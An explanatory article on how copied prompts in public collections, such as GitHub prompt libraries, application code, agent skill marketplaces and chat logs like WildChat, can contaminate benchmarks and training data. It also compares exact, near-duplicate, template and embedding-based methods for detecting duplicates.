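# Duplicate prompts in public collections and how they contaminate evaluation and research datasets

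## Public prompt collections and the argument that duplicates spoil them

A prompt is the text someone gives to a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. People have published prompts for others to reuse since about late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and researchers now collect them to test models, train them and study how people use them. People also copy each other's prompts, often without saying so. One copy of a prompt may therefore be in a test while another is in the tested model's training data, and the model's score could partly reflect its training on that text. Copies can also make differences between two groups of prompts harder to detect if the same prompt is in both.

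### Prompts, templates and skills

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting research, gives "Write a poem about trees." as a simple prompt. A prompt template is a prompt with slots that a person or program fills in at each use. The survey's template for the same request is "Write a poem about the following topic: {USER_INPUT}", and filling the slot with "trees" produces a prompt. One template can therefore produce thousands of prompts that differ only in what fills the slot.

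A developer who builds an application on a language model usually writes a standing instruction, which the model receives along with whatever users type. OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt engineering* calls this a developer message; many researchers call it a system prompt. One example in the guide tells a coding assistant to name variables in snake case (words joined by underscores) and to leave Markdown formatting out of its replies. The word "prompt" covers both standing instructions and one-off requests.

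An agent skill is a reusable set of instructions, usually in a file called SKILL.md, that tells an AI agent how to do a kind of task. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools, such as a file system. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard two months later. The sample file in Agent Skills' *What are skills?*, the introduction to the standard, has the name "pdf-processing", a one-line description of when to use it, and instructions for extracting text and filling in forms. An agent reads only the name and description at first, and opens the rest when a task matches. Since a skill is a folder of files, anyone who downloads one can edit it and publish the result.

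### Where public prompts come from

Some repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, contain only prompts. Li, Masri and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, found that most of these were made to collect a large number of prompts, while others hold the prompts for one application or serve as teaching material. The large collections seldom name the author of a prompt. The best known is prompts.chat, which began in December 2022 as Awesome ChatGPT Prompts. People copy such collections whole. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, has a mirror of prompts.chat and another user's duplicate of that mirror.

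Other prompts are stored in application code, where OpenAI advises developers to keep them, so they are public whenever the code is. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected prompts of this kind by searching GitHub for code that uses either of two popular programming interfaces, then tracing the text that the code passes to the model. They call these prompts "transactional", because software sends them repeatedly as part of an automated process, and contrast them with the "interactive" prompts that a person types in a conversation. Many public projects now also contain instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers tell a coding agent how to work on the project.

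Agent skills also circulate through GitHub and online marketplaces such as SkillsMP. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* that people copy a skill, rename it, translate the instructions or replace a block of code, and publish it as new. Skills usually have no field for provenance, the record of where a prompt came from, who wrote it and when, so someone browsing a marketplace can't easily tell an original from its modified copies.

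Unlike the other sources, published chat logs record what people typed and usually what the model answered. WildChat contains conversations that volunteers held with free chatbots, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a public demonstration and a site for comparing models. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. Logs can include prompts from any of the other sources, because users can paste prompts from public libraries into a chat. One log can also contain all of another, as the expanded release of WildChat contains the earlier one.

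Finally, some builders merge older datasets into new ones, which can create duplicates without anyone copying prompts by hand. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) report that builders rarely start from scratch when they make datasets for post-training, the later stages of training that shape a general text predictor into a usable assistant. The mathematics dataset Fast-Math-R1-SFT, for example, includes two older datasets, OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData, but Light-R1-SFTData already contained OpenR1-Math-220k. Researchers who study prompts also reuse collections. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of how developers revise their prompts, started from PromptSet, an existing collection of prompts from Python projects on GitHub.

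### What researchers do with them

One use of public prompt collections is to build a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a way of scoring a model's answers. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests how well models follow the instructions that agents receive, and some of its system prompts come from agents in GitHub repositories.

Prompts also serve as training data, the examples from which a model learns. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned its open language model, Olmo 3, by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 302,406 of these examples, about one in seven, as coming from WildChat.

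A third use is to compare groups of prompts. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, asked whether seven conversation datasets, including WildChat and ShareChat, give the same picture of how people use chatbots. They trained a classifier to guess which dataset a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. A conversation that appeared in two datasets would have had no single right answer, and Suh and Chang removed duplicates within and across the datasets before they began.

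### One copied prompt, followed through

All three uses can involve a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which researchers hold back to measure how the model performs on new material. Sometimes one team makes both by splitting a single collection. Often different groups make them, as when a company trains a model and a university publishes the benchmark.

A copied prompt can end up in both training data and a benchmark, as an invented example shows. A teacher puts this prompt in a GitHub repository: "You are a chemistry tutor. Never give the final answer. Ask one guiding question at a time." A student copies it into a repository of study prompts without the teacher's name. A research team building a benchmark takes the prompt from the teacher's repository, adds a message in which a user begs for the answer to a homework problem, and counts the model as failing if it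 gives the answer. Another team, building training data, finds the student's copy and writes model replies that obey it. A company then trains a model on the second team's data and reports its score on the first team's benchmark. The model has been trained on the same instruction that the benchmark tests, even though nobody cheated and neither team looked at the other's files.

This is contamination, which means that the tested model learned from data containing a test item or a close copy of it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for benchmark samples that enter pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast quantities of text. The wider definition is more useful for prompts because many prompt datasets enter only at later stages. The contamination in the example is partial,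 since the training data contain the tutor's instruction but not the begging user or the scoring rule.

A third team might download both repositories, pool them, and divide the pool at random into a training set and a test set. If the teacher's version falls into one and the student's version into the other, the team has split leakage, which means that copies of the same prompt appear in two sets that are meant to be separate. Duplicates can also distort a study that involves no training. A researcher who compares prompts by teachers with prompts by students would count the tutor prompt in both groups, and the groups would look more alike than they are.

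These two problems have different remedies with similar names. Deduplication removes every copy of a prompt after the first within a collection. Decontamination removes from training data whatever matches the items of a test set. Deduplication would solve the third team's problem if the team did it before the split, since a single remaining copy cannot be on both sides. It would not help the team with the training data, whose collection holds only the student's copy. That team would need decontamination, and to do it they would have to know that the benchmark exists and obtain its text. Decontamination does not remove repeated prompts that are absent from the test set.

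Large training projects may both deduplicate and decontaminate their data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a project that removed exact and approximate duplicates from its pretraining web text and separately ran a new decontamination method on the data for a later stage.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about duplicate prompts is easy to state in a sentence ("people copy prompts, so results are wrong"), but the sentence skips several steps. Written out, the argument has four premises:

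1. Copies of the same prompt are common in public sources.
2. People who build benchmarks, training sets and comparison studies draw on the sources that hold those copies.
3. Copies therefore reach both the test and whatever it is meant to be separate from, such as a training set or the other group in a comparison.
4. Their presence on both sides changes the measured result.

The conclusion needs all four, and each can fail while the others hold.

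The first can be checked by counting, as several studies of GitHub prompts have done. The count depends on how much two texts must share to qualify as copies, and probably also on the kind of prompt. Anyone can use the chemistry tutor, but a prompt that refers to one company's files and customers is of little use to anybody else, so a collection of such prompts might contain hardly any copies.

The examples above give the second premise considerable support, though builders have other sources of prompts. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset consists of conversations that the company paid crowdworkers to hold. *AGENTIF* supplements its GitHub prompts with prompts from industrial agents, which its makers needed permission to release.

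Much of the difficulty is with the inference in the third premise, because builders can draw on a public source without copying its text into their test. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, surveyed public instruction files on GitHub, broke the requirements it found into single rules, and rewrote those rules. The benchmark may still ask for the same things as the public files, but it does not reproduce them. Builders can also take precautions when they use one source for both a benchmark and training data. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a pool of public system prompts. It first filtered out partially duplicated prompts, then held out 14 for the benchmark and kept 1,850 for fine-tuning. Filtering before splitting is the right order, although it protects only against copies that the filter can detect.

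Some precautions cover only part of the risk. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) introduces AGIT-Instruct, a benchmark for writing agent instruction files, and keeps all the files from any one repository on the same side of the split. This prevents leakage from repetition within a repository, but on its own it would not catch a file copied into another repository. *AGENTIF* asks that nobody train on its benchmark, but a laboratory could comply and still train on the GitHub repositories from which some of the prompts came. Al-Lawati and colleagues raise the same difficulty for benchmarks in general, saying that leaving out the original is not enough because people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets.

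Even if copies do cross over, the fourth premise does not follow. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) distinguishes whether a model has seen a test item from how much this changed its score, and points out that an example may appear in training without changing the model's behaviour. A change in scores need not change the conclusion either, since two models that gain equally from the same copies keep their ranking. Singh's experiment did find that models scored higher on tasks when their training had included the private fact that determined the right answer. But that fact amounts to the answer key, whereas a system prompt copied between repositories usually comes without an answer.

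## When two prompts count as the same

To count copies, a researcher needs a rule for deciding when two prompts are the same. Under the strictest rule, only identical text counts. Looser rules also count prompts that differ by small edits, share a template, or make the same request in different words. The table applies each rule to the earlier chemistry tutor prompt: "You are a chemistry tutor. Never give the final answer. Ask one guiding question at a time."

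| Level of sameness | A second prompt that matches | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text (exact duplicate) | The same characters in the same order | Hashing |
| Identical after normalising | The same words in lower case, with extra spaces | Normalising, then hashing |
| Mostly shared wording (near-duplicate) | The same prompt with "Be patient." at the end | N-grams and Jaccard similarity |
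| Same template, different slot values | The same prompt with "physics" in place of "chemistry" | Finding the fixed text |
| Same request in other words (semantic duplicate) | "Teach me chemistry by asking questions one by one, and don't tell me the solution." | Embeddings |

### Identical text

Programs usually find exact duplicates by hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and identical texts always get identical codes. The program computes a code for every prompt, groups the prompts whose codes match, and keeps the first in each group. With a function such as SHA-256, two different texts are so unlikely to share a code that researchers ignore the possibility. Hashing is fast because the program handles each prompt once instead of comparing every pair.

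A single extra space changes the code completely, and so do invisible differences. Schelpe (2026), in *Merlin*, checked a commercial deduplication program against a short reference script on 640 prompts, and their results differed on five. All five mixed Windows and Unix line endings, which look the same on screen. The Windows endings contain an extra character, which the script removed and the program kept.

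Normalising removes most differences of this kind. Before hashing, the program converts the text to lower case, reduces runs of spaces to one and makes the line endings uniform. This is usually harmless in prose, but it can merge prompts that differ in substance if they contain code. Python, for example, uses indentation to show which lines belong together.

The definition of an exact duplicate can require more than matching text. When Basmov and colleagues cleaned their collection of prompts from GitHub code, they removed a prompt as an exact repeat only if its text, file path and timestamp all matched another's. They kept repeated text from a different file or date and marked it as a duplicate, so the deduplicated dataset still contains more than one copy of some prompts.

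### Mostly shared wording

To find near-duplicates, a program can break each prompt into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The first two 3-grams of the tutor prompt are "you are a" and "are a chemistry". If A and B are the sets of n-grams in two prompts, their Jaccard similarity is

J = |A∩B| / |A∪B|,

the number of n-grams that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

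The tutor prompt has 17 words and therefore 15 3-grams. Changing "chemistry" to "physics" alters the three that contain the word, so the two prompts share 12 of the 18 distinct 3-grams between them, and J = 12/18 = 0.67. Researchers often set the threshold at 0.8 or 0.9, which would not count these prompts as near-duplicates. The same edit in the middle of a 500-word prompt would give 0.99. J also depends on n. The chemistry and physics prompts score 0.88 on single words and 0.53 on 5-grams, so a threshold means little unless the researcher also reports n.

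Comparing every pair in a large collection is too slow. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) looked for near-duplicates among 1,670,103 prompts, which form about 1.4 trillion pairs. Like many such studies, it used MinHash, a fast way to estimate Jaccard similarity:

1. Apply a hash function to every n-gram in a prompt and keep only the smallest value.
2. Repeat with other hash functions, for example 128 in all, to get a "signature" of 128 numbers.
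3. Compare two signatures. The share of positions at which they agree is an estimate of J.

The method works because each n-gram in the combined set A∪B is equally likely to get the smallest value. The two prompts have the same smallest value when the n-gram that gets it occurs in both, which has probability |A∩B| / |A∪B|. With 128 hash functions, the estimate for the two tutor prompts would typically be off by about 0.04.

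Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing every pair of signatures. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and considers only pairs that match on at least one whole band. A pair with similarity J passes with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used seven bands of three numbers on WildChat's 4-grams, and the dataset shrank from about 990,000 conversations to about 520,000. With those settings, a pair passes 99% of the time if J is 0.8, but also 61% of the time if J is 0.5. Because the cutoff is gradual, some projects add a second check. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) counted a pair as duplicates only if their edit similarity, a measure of how few changes turn one text into the other, was also above 0.8.

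### Same template

Jaccard similarity doesn't reliably identify shared templates because the score depends on what fills the slots. Two 40-word prompts that differ only in a one-word slot in the middle score 0.85. If the template is 40 words followed by a 40-word slot, two prompts made from it score about 0.32. Each pair comes from a single template, but only the first would pass a threshold of 0.8.

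Prompts in application code often mark the slots to be filled in, so a program can hash the fixed text around them. Chat logs contain only the filled-in versions, so researchers have to work out the template. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trained models to imitate users, did this by counting the 7-grams in the opening messages of WildChat conversations and examining the most frequent by hand. One template appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations, which a study could reasonably count as 81,196 prompts or as one.

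### Same request in other words

Semantic duplicates may have no phrase in common, so researchers look for them with an embedding model. The model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and tends to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes the procedure in a semantic cache, a system that stores answers and reuses them for similar questions. The cache turns a new question into a vector **q** of 384 numbers, then computes its cosine similarity with the vector **e** of each stored question:

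sim(**q**, **e**) = (**q** · **e**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**e**‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the best match scores at least 0.90, the cache returns the stored answer. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94, even though "weather India" has too few words to form a 3-gram. Other projects use different thresholds. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, has used 0.7 to decide whether a prompt is new.

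Semantic caches are a good test of embeddings, because a false match can produce a wrong answer. *InstCache* (2024) used a language model to check matches made by GPTCache, a widely used cache, by asking whether the two questions would have similar answers. 30% of the matches failed at a similarity threshold of 0.9 and 34% failed at 0.95, so a stricter threshold did not help. *TweakLLM* (2025) got better results with pairs of similar questions from Quora, where about 90% of matches were right at a threshold of 0.70 and up to 97% at 0.97. But at 0.97 the cache found only about a fifth of the correct matches. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the scores of right and wrong matches overlap heavily, so no single threshold separates them well.

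### How the definition changes the count

In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried several definitions of a duplicate on a library of 216,938 agent skills. No two skills had the same identifier. After normalising, 4.5% had the same text as at least one other skill. Using 5-grams and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, 11.5% had a near-duplicate. With embeddings and a cosine threshold of 0.9, the share ranged from 49% to 93% across seven embedding models. When they read the high-scoring pairs, they found different skills on related topics, so they rejected the embedding results. They regard 11.5% as a lower bound because n-grams miss paraphrases.

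These percentages include every member of a duplicate group. Other studies count only the copies that deduplication would remove. A group of five adds five to the first count and four to the second. If every group were a pair, the first count would be double the second.

Duplicate percentages are easy to misread when it is unclear what they are shares of. Schelpe's *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, on 13,197 user prompts from WildChat, exact matching "captures 5.81% of duplicates" and MinHash, using 3-grams and a threshold of 0.9, captures 31.32%. These figures are probably shares of all the prompts, or about 770 and 4,130 of them. Taken literally, they would mean that both methods missed most of the duplicates, but calculating that would require a list of all the true duplicates, and the study describes none. The figures could also count either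 every member of each duplicate group or only the surplus copies. On any of these readings, MinHash found 5.4 times as much as exact matching, provided that both figures use the same one.

The extra matches probably come mostly from longer prompts. If someone replaces one word in the middle of a prompt, the two versions reach a 3-gram similarity of 0.9 only if the prompt has at least 59 words.

Zhu and colleagues built a detector, SkillReuse, for agent skills that people have copied and then edited. They adapted four types of "clone" from research on copied program code and tested the detector on 300 pairs of skills. Of the 150 clone pairs, 75 come from GitHub forks, which are copies that GitHub records as derived from another repository, and the team made the other 75 by automatically altering real skills. Most of the 150 non-clone pairs come from the same category, such as two skills for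 the same software, so they share a lot of vocabulary. The last two columns of the table give the share of clones that each method found.

| Clone type | Example | Pairs | MinHash | SkillReuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near-verbatim | A 20,056-character skill for Word documents, unchanged | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Relabelled | One new category line in a 17,056-character file | 25 | 100% | 100% |
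| 3. Partly edited | About 2,700 characters added to a 10,600-character skill | 50 | 94% | 100% |
| 4. Restructured or rewritten | A skill with its 26 blocks of code moved to linked files | 57 | 19% | 81% |

SkillReuse does better on restructured skills because it compares the metadata, the prose and the code separately, as well as the whole file, so it can detect a copy that has the original description but not the code. On a larger set of 450 pairs, it found about 75% of the restructured skills.

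Zhu and colleagues then ran SkillReuse on 137,470 skills from the SkillsMP marketplace. Exact hashing reduced the collection to 117,454 different files, a factor of 1.17. SkillReuse reduced the same collection to 56,043 groups, a factor of 2.45. The researchers call the 2.45 figure conservative because they used the strictest threshold they tested.

However, the figure of 2.45 may be too high, because the method puts skills A and C in the same group if both resemble B, even when A and C are quite different. The largest group has 61,651 skills, 45% of the total, and they are probably not all versions of one skill. Without that group, the number of remaining skills would shrink by a factor of only 1.35. Zhu and colleagues say that, of their results, this ratio is the most sensitive to the choice of threshold. Exact matching can't group different skills in this way, because if A is identical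 to B and B to C, then A is identical to C.

### Hard cases

Changing "Never give the final answer" to "Always give the final answer" reverses the instruction, but only three 3-grams change, so J is again 0.67. Jaccard similarity cannot distinguish this edit from the harmless change of subject to physics.

Embeddings often have the same trouble with negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original, and the ninth scored both the same. But in a larger test, where people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models scored the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to the way these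 models learn to represent a word by the words around it, since opposites tend to appear in similar contexts.

*MOLDCAST* (2026) collected pairs of nearly identical Wikipedia sentences, from before and after a factual edit, that lead to opposite verdicts on the same claim. The edit changed a number in 61% of the test cases and added or removed a negation in only 1%, so checking for words like "not" and "never" would miss almost all of these differences.

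**One system prompt with different user messages.** If two conversations share a 500-word system prompt but have unrelated 20-word user messages, their full texts have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.93. A program that compares whole conversations would classify them as near-duplicates even though the users want different things. *Semantic Caching of Contextual Summaries for Efficient Question-Answering with Language Models* (2025) recommends matching on the user's question for this reason. But a researcher testing how well models follow system prompts would want to know that the system prompts match. Comparing the two parts separately and reporting both results is safest.

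The maths problem "If 3 pens cost $6, what do 5 pens cost?" has the same template as a version with 4 pens and $12, but a different answer. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) notes that similarity and answer correctness are different quantities. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a test on shopping requests that had the same structure but never repeated. Exact matching correctly found nothing to reuse, while every match GPTCache found was wrong. A researcher checking whether a benchmark's answers have leaked should therefore treat the two pen problems as different, but one measuring how varied the benchmark is should treat them as the same, because a thousand such problems test one skill.

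A prompt and its French translation may share no n-grams, yet a model might learn much the same from both. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* with 1,000 web documents and their machine translations into Chinese, French and German. They calculated each text's gradient, the direction training on it would push the model's parameters. They then compared the cosine similarity between the gradients of a document and its translation with the similarity for unrelated English documents. In more capable models, translations were consistently more alike than unrelated documents. In weaker models they often were not, because the language itself dominated the gradient.

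Whether a translation is a duplicate may therefore depend on the model. Kazdan and colleagues define two texts as "effective duplicates" for a given model if the cosine similarity of their gradients is close enough to 1. Their evidence comes from web documents, which are usually much longer than prompts. It also concerns what a model would learn, and doesn't directly show whether its test score would rise.

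If two people both type "hello", their prompts are exact duplicates, but neither person copied the other. Matching text is better evidence of copying when it is long, because two people are very unlikely to write the same 20,000 characters independently. Even then, the text may come from a tool that both people used. Sha and colleagues found groups of identical skills whose whole text was "Follow the instructions in ./workflow.md", a software-generated placeholder. Zhu and colleagues caution that some of their own clone pairs may come from people who arrived at similar skills separately. Proving copying requires evidence of provenance, such as a record of a fork.

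Very short prompts also need a separate rule. "Hello" and "thanks" contain no 3-grams, so the Jaccard formula gives 0/0, and a badly written program could treat every one-word prompt as a copy of every other.

### Which definition suits which use

No definition handles all of these cases well, so the choice has to depend on the use, especially on whether a false match or a missed one does more harm.

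Hashing normalised prompts is a good first step in removing surplus copies from training data, followed by n-gram matching at a high threshold. A false match deletes a prompt worth keeping. Deleting everything above a cosine threshold would be too risky, because Sha and colleagues' embedding models flagged between half and nearly all of a library of mostly distinct skills as duplicates. Someone who wants variety might also limit the number of prompts from any one template.

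A looser definition of a duplicate is better for splitting a collection into training and test sets. Researchers can group prompts that share a template or most of their wording, and keep each group in the same set. A false match does little harm because it moves a prompt without deleting it.

A broad search makes sense for decontamination because a missed copy can inflate a score. Jaccard similarity is the wrong measure for this search. If the 17-word tutor prompt sits inside a 500-word training example, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.03, although the whole prompt is there. A better measure is the share of the test prompt's n-grams that appear in the training example, which here is 100%. The team behind Tülu 3, an open family of models, chose n-grams over embeddings for this task. N-grams will miss translations and paraphrases, but embeddings can suggest candidates for these, as long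 as a person or a second model checks them.

Studies of people's behaviour should often keep identical prompts. If a thousand users type "hello", deleting 999 of the messages would hide how common that message is. Such studies do need to remove duplicate records of the same conversation, which can arise, for example, when one log contains another. To identify these, researchers need to match the user and the time as well as the text.

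## How often prompts repeat in public collections

Studies of each main kind of public source have all found repeated prompts. The most useful measure is the share of surplus copies, meaning every copy of a prompt after the first. In prompts from application code, the share is about a third in one dataset and nearly half in another. In a sample of prompt libraries, it is between 6% and 10%. Chat logs are harder to summarise because one template can account for much of the repetition. Part of the variation comes from method, since the studies collected different material and defined duplicates differently.

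### Prompt libraries

Li and colleagues studied GitHub repositories that store prompts and no program code. They searched for repositories dating from December 2021 to December 2023 that had "prompts" in the name or description and at least ten stars from users. They inspected the 284 candidates by hand and kept the 92 that contained prompts. After dropping 720 prompts in other languages, they had 24,800 in English.

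Prompts counted as duplicates only if their text was identical. By this measure, 2,507 prompts (10.1%) were duplicates. Of these, 1,846 were "duplicated instances" of 830 different prompts that recurred within a repository (internal duplication). The other 661 were instances of 260 prompts that recurred across repositories (external duplication). Twelve repositories had internal duplicates, 15 had external ones, and five of these had both.

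It is unclear whether an "instance" can be the original. If a prompt appears three times, that could mean three instances, or one original and two instances. The choice affects how many surplus copies there are:

- If instances include originals, and no prompt belongs to both the internal and the external set, the 2,507 instances represent 830 + 260 = 1,090 different prompts. Deduplication would remove the other 1,417, or 5.7% of the collection.
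- If instances exclude originals, deduplication would remove all 2,507, or 10.1%.

Li and colleagues do not say which they mean, and their numbers fit either reading. Some prompts might also belong to both sets. If all 260 externally repeated prompts belonged to both, the 5.7% would rise to 6.8%.

External duplication matters more for contamination. A training team that avoids the repository behind a benchmark also avoids any copies inside it, but not copies in other repositories. The 661 external instances are only 2.7% of the collection, or 1.6% after subtracting one original for each of the 260 prompts. Most of the repetition in these libraries is therefore within single repositories, where it is less worrying.

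These percentages mainly describe a few very large lists. Eight of the 92 repositories hold 90.8% of the prompts, and the other 84 share about 2,300. Li and colleagues do not break the duplicates down by repository, so one carelessly kept list could contain most of the internal ones. External copying could also be much more common in small repositories than it is overall. If all 661 external instances were in the smaller 84, they would be 29% of the prompts there.

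Li and colleagues write that external duplication indicates "potential contamination risks". They infer this from the copies they counted in public sources, and did not compare the prompts with any benchmark or training set. Their count therefore provides no evidence on whether copies appear in both a test and the data that should be separate from it.

### Prompts in application code

Prompts inside programs repeat far more often. Basmov and colleagues extracted 145,553 pieces of text from 95,434 Python files in 51,393 repositories. They discarded those with no readable content, such as empty strings and lone placeholders, and exact repeats with the same file path and timestamp. This left 85,209 prompts. Removing repeats across files left 57,640, so 27,569 of the 85,209 prompts (32%) were extra copies. The share might have been higher if they had kept the repeats within files.

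The repeated prompts form 8,169 duplicate groups. Most are pairs, but pairs account for less than a fifth of the surplus copies. The last column of the table gives estimates based on the group sizes and the total of 27,569.

| Copies in the group | Share of groups | Surplus copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6% | about 5,200 |
| 3 | 15.8% | about 2,600 |
| 4 | 6.2% | about 1,500 |
| 5 to 7 | 7.3% | 2,400 to 3,600 |
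| 8 to 580 | 7.1% | 14,700 to 15,900 |

More than half of the surplus copies come from fewer than 600 prompts. The most common prompt, which appears 580 times, is a template with slots for a text and a question. It instructs the model to answer the question "as detailed as possible" from the text, and to say so if the answer is not there. Hundreds of developers are very unlikely to have written the same instructions independently, with the same grammatical error ("as detailed as" for "in as much detail as").

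Basmov and colleagues do not separate duplicates within a repository from duplicates across repositories, and they do not describe filtering out forks. However, their search returned fewer than two files per repository on average, so the largest groups of duplicates probably span many repositories.

An earlier dataset, *PromptSet* (Pister, Paul and colleagues, 2024), has an even higher rate of duplication. Its prompts come from Python files on GitHub that used any of four popular libraries for working with language models. When collection ended in January 2024, it had covered 93,142 of an estimated 153,000 matching files. Of the 118,862 prompts extracted, 61,448 were distinct, so 48% were surplus copies.

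This figure excludes forks, but it can still include copied prompts. GitHub does not record a fork when a developer pastes a prompt from somebody else's project into a new one.

The 48% may overstate how much people copy, because the extraction rules overlap. One rule collected the value of any variable with "prompt" or "template" in its name. Another collected text passed to a template-building tool in LangChain, one of the four libraries. If a developer stores a prompt in a variable called "qa_template" and then passes it to that tool, both rules match it, even though the developer wrote it only once. The software also replaced variables with their values before looking for prompts, so the same text could turn up both where the developer defined it and where the program used it.

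Pister and colleagues appear to have dealt with at least some of this overlap, because the matches for the seven rules add up to 167,649, which is 48,787 more than the total of 118,862. They do not say whether they removed every double match. The possible error is large, because extracting every prompt twice would produce a surplus of 50% without any copying. Double extraction is unlikely to explain the whole surplus, though, since Basmov and colleagues removed repeats within files and still found a surplus of 32%.

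Fragments may also inflate counts of repeated prompts. Basmov and colleagues examined PromptSet and confirmed the finding in *Prompting in the Wild* that it contains many incomplete prompts. Of its 61,448 distinct strings, 3,467 have ten characters or fewer. Strings that short can easily recur by chance, and a repeated fragment does not show that anyone copied a whole prompt.

Pister and colleagues also processed 13,748 messages from DevGPT, a dataset of software developers' conversations with ChatGPT. Only 512 (3.7%) were surplus copies. Developers may repeat themselves less in conversation because each message concerns a particular problem, whereas people can copy a prompt in a program along with the code around it. The real difference is probably smaller, though, because overlapping extraction rules could have inflated the figure for code but not the one for conversations.

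### Agent skills

Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, collected 40,285 agent skill listings from the marketplace skills.sh up to 5 February 2026. After they converted the names to lower case and removed special characters, 46.3% of the listings shared a name with at least one other, and a few names appeared more than 100 times. Keeping one listing per name would remove about a third of the listings.

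Ling and colleagues describe 46.3% of the listings as duplicates based on their names, but the true share of copied skills could be higher or lower. Two developers could each write a skill called "code-review" without having seen the other's. Matching names also misses copies that someone has renamed, a practice that Zhu and colleagues observed. Ling and colleagues also compared names and descriptions with an embedding model, but the descriptions were short and often followed templates, so the scores did not reliably separate duplicates from loosely related skills.

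Studies that compare the text itself find fewer exact copies. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) built *OpenSkillRisk*, a benchmark of unsafe skills, starting with 224,270 skills downloaded from two marketplaces, SkillsMP and Skills.rest. They removed skills with missing or very short instruction files, non-English skills, and skills whose normalised text had the same hash as another's. These steps left 175,891 skills, 21.6% fewer.

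Liu and colleagues do not report how much of the reduction came from each filter, so their numbers give only an upper limit on the duplicate rate. All the remaining skills have different texts, so surplus copies made up at most 21.6% of the original collection. The same calculation gives a limit of 15.9% for SkillsMP alone. This is consistent with the study by Zhu and colleagues, in which exact matching removed 14.6% of a SkillsMP collection.

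Near-duplicates are more common, at least on GitHub. Sha and colleagues reported that 11.5% of the skills in their library had a near-duplicate, but the rate differed greatly by source. Software had generated 114,565 of the skills from scientific papers and technical documents, and these contained almost no near-duplicates. The other 102,373 came from public repositories and a marketplace, and about 24% of them had a near-duplicate. The expected rate for skills collected from public sources is therefore closer to 24%.

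| Source of the skills | Number | Share with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from papers and documents | 114,565 | at most 0.01% in any subject area |
| GitHub, through code search | 90,052 | 26.9% |
| GitHub, in a small curated set | 932 | 65.0% |
| ClawHub marketplace | 11,389 | 5.4% |

Sha and colleagues attribute the 65% rate in the curated set to the choice of popular skills, which people copy most. Some of the matches may also be a single skill that both the curators and the code search found. If popularity is the main reason, a benchmark builder who selects well-known prompts is likely to choose ones with many copies elsewhere, and the average rate for the whole source will understate the risk of contamination.

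### Chat logs

In WildChat, one template may account for most of the known repetition. *Flipping the Dialogue* removed near-duplicates from 478,498 English conversations and kept 384,336, a reduction of 19.7%. The template appears in 81,196 conversations, which could make up 86% of the 94,162 removed. Without it, the reduction would be about 3%.

The 3% figure probably underestimates all other repetition, because the researchers inspected only the most frequent patterns and could have missed a prompt that appeared ten or twenty times. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* removed nearly half of a larger WildChat sample as near-duplicates, but its settings were loose and probably caught some conversations that were not.

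Different releases of a log can overlap too. WildChat-1M has about 838,000 conversations with toxic ones removed. A researcher who pooled it with the expanded release, WildChat-4.8M, could count hundreds of thousands of conversations twice, even if no user had repeated a prompt.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a model on WildChat-1M to imitate users. To test how well their results generalised, they made a second imitation of users from WildChat-4.8M, using only conversations that did not overlap with the first release in dates or chatbots. Separating the data by date removes repeated records, though a user could still type an old prompt again later.

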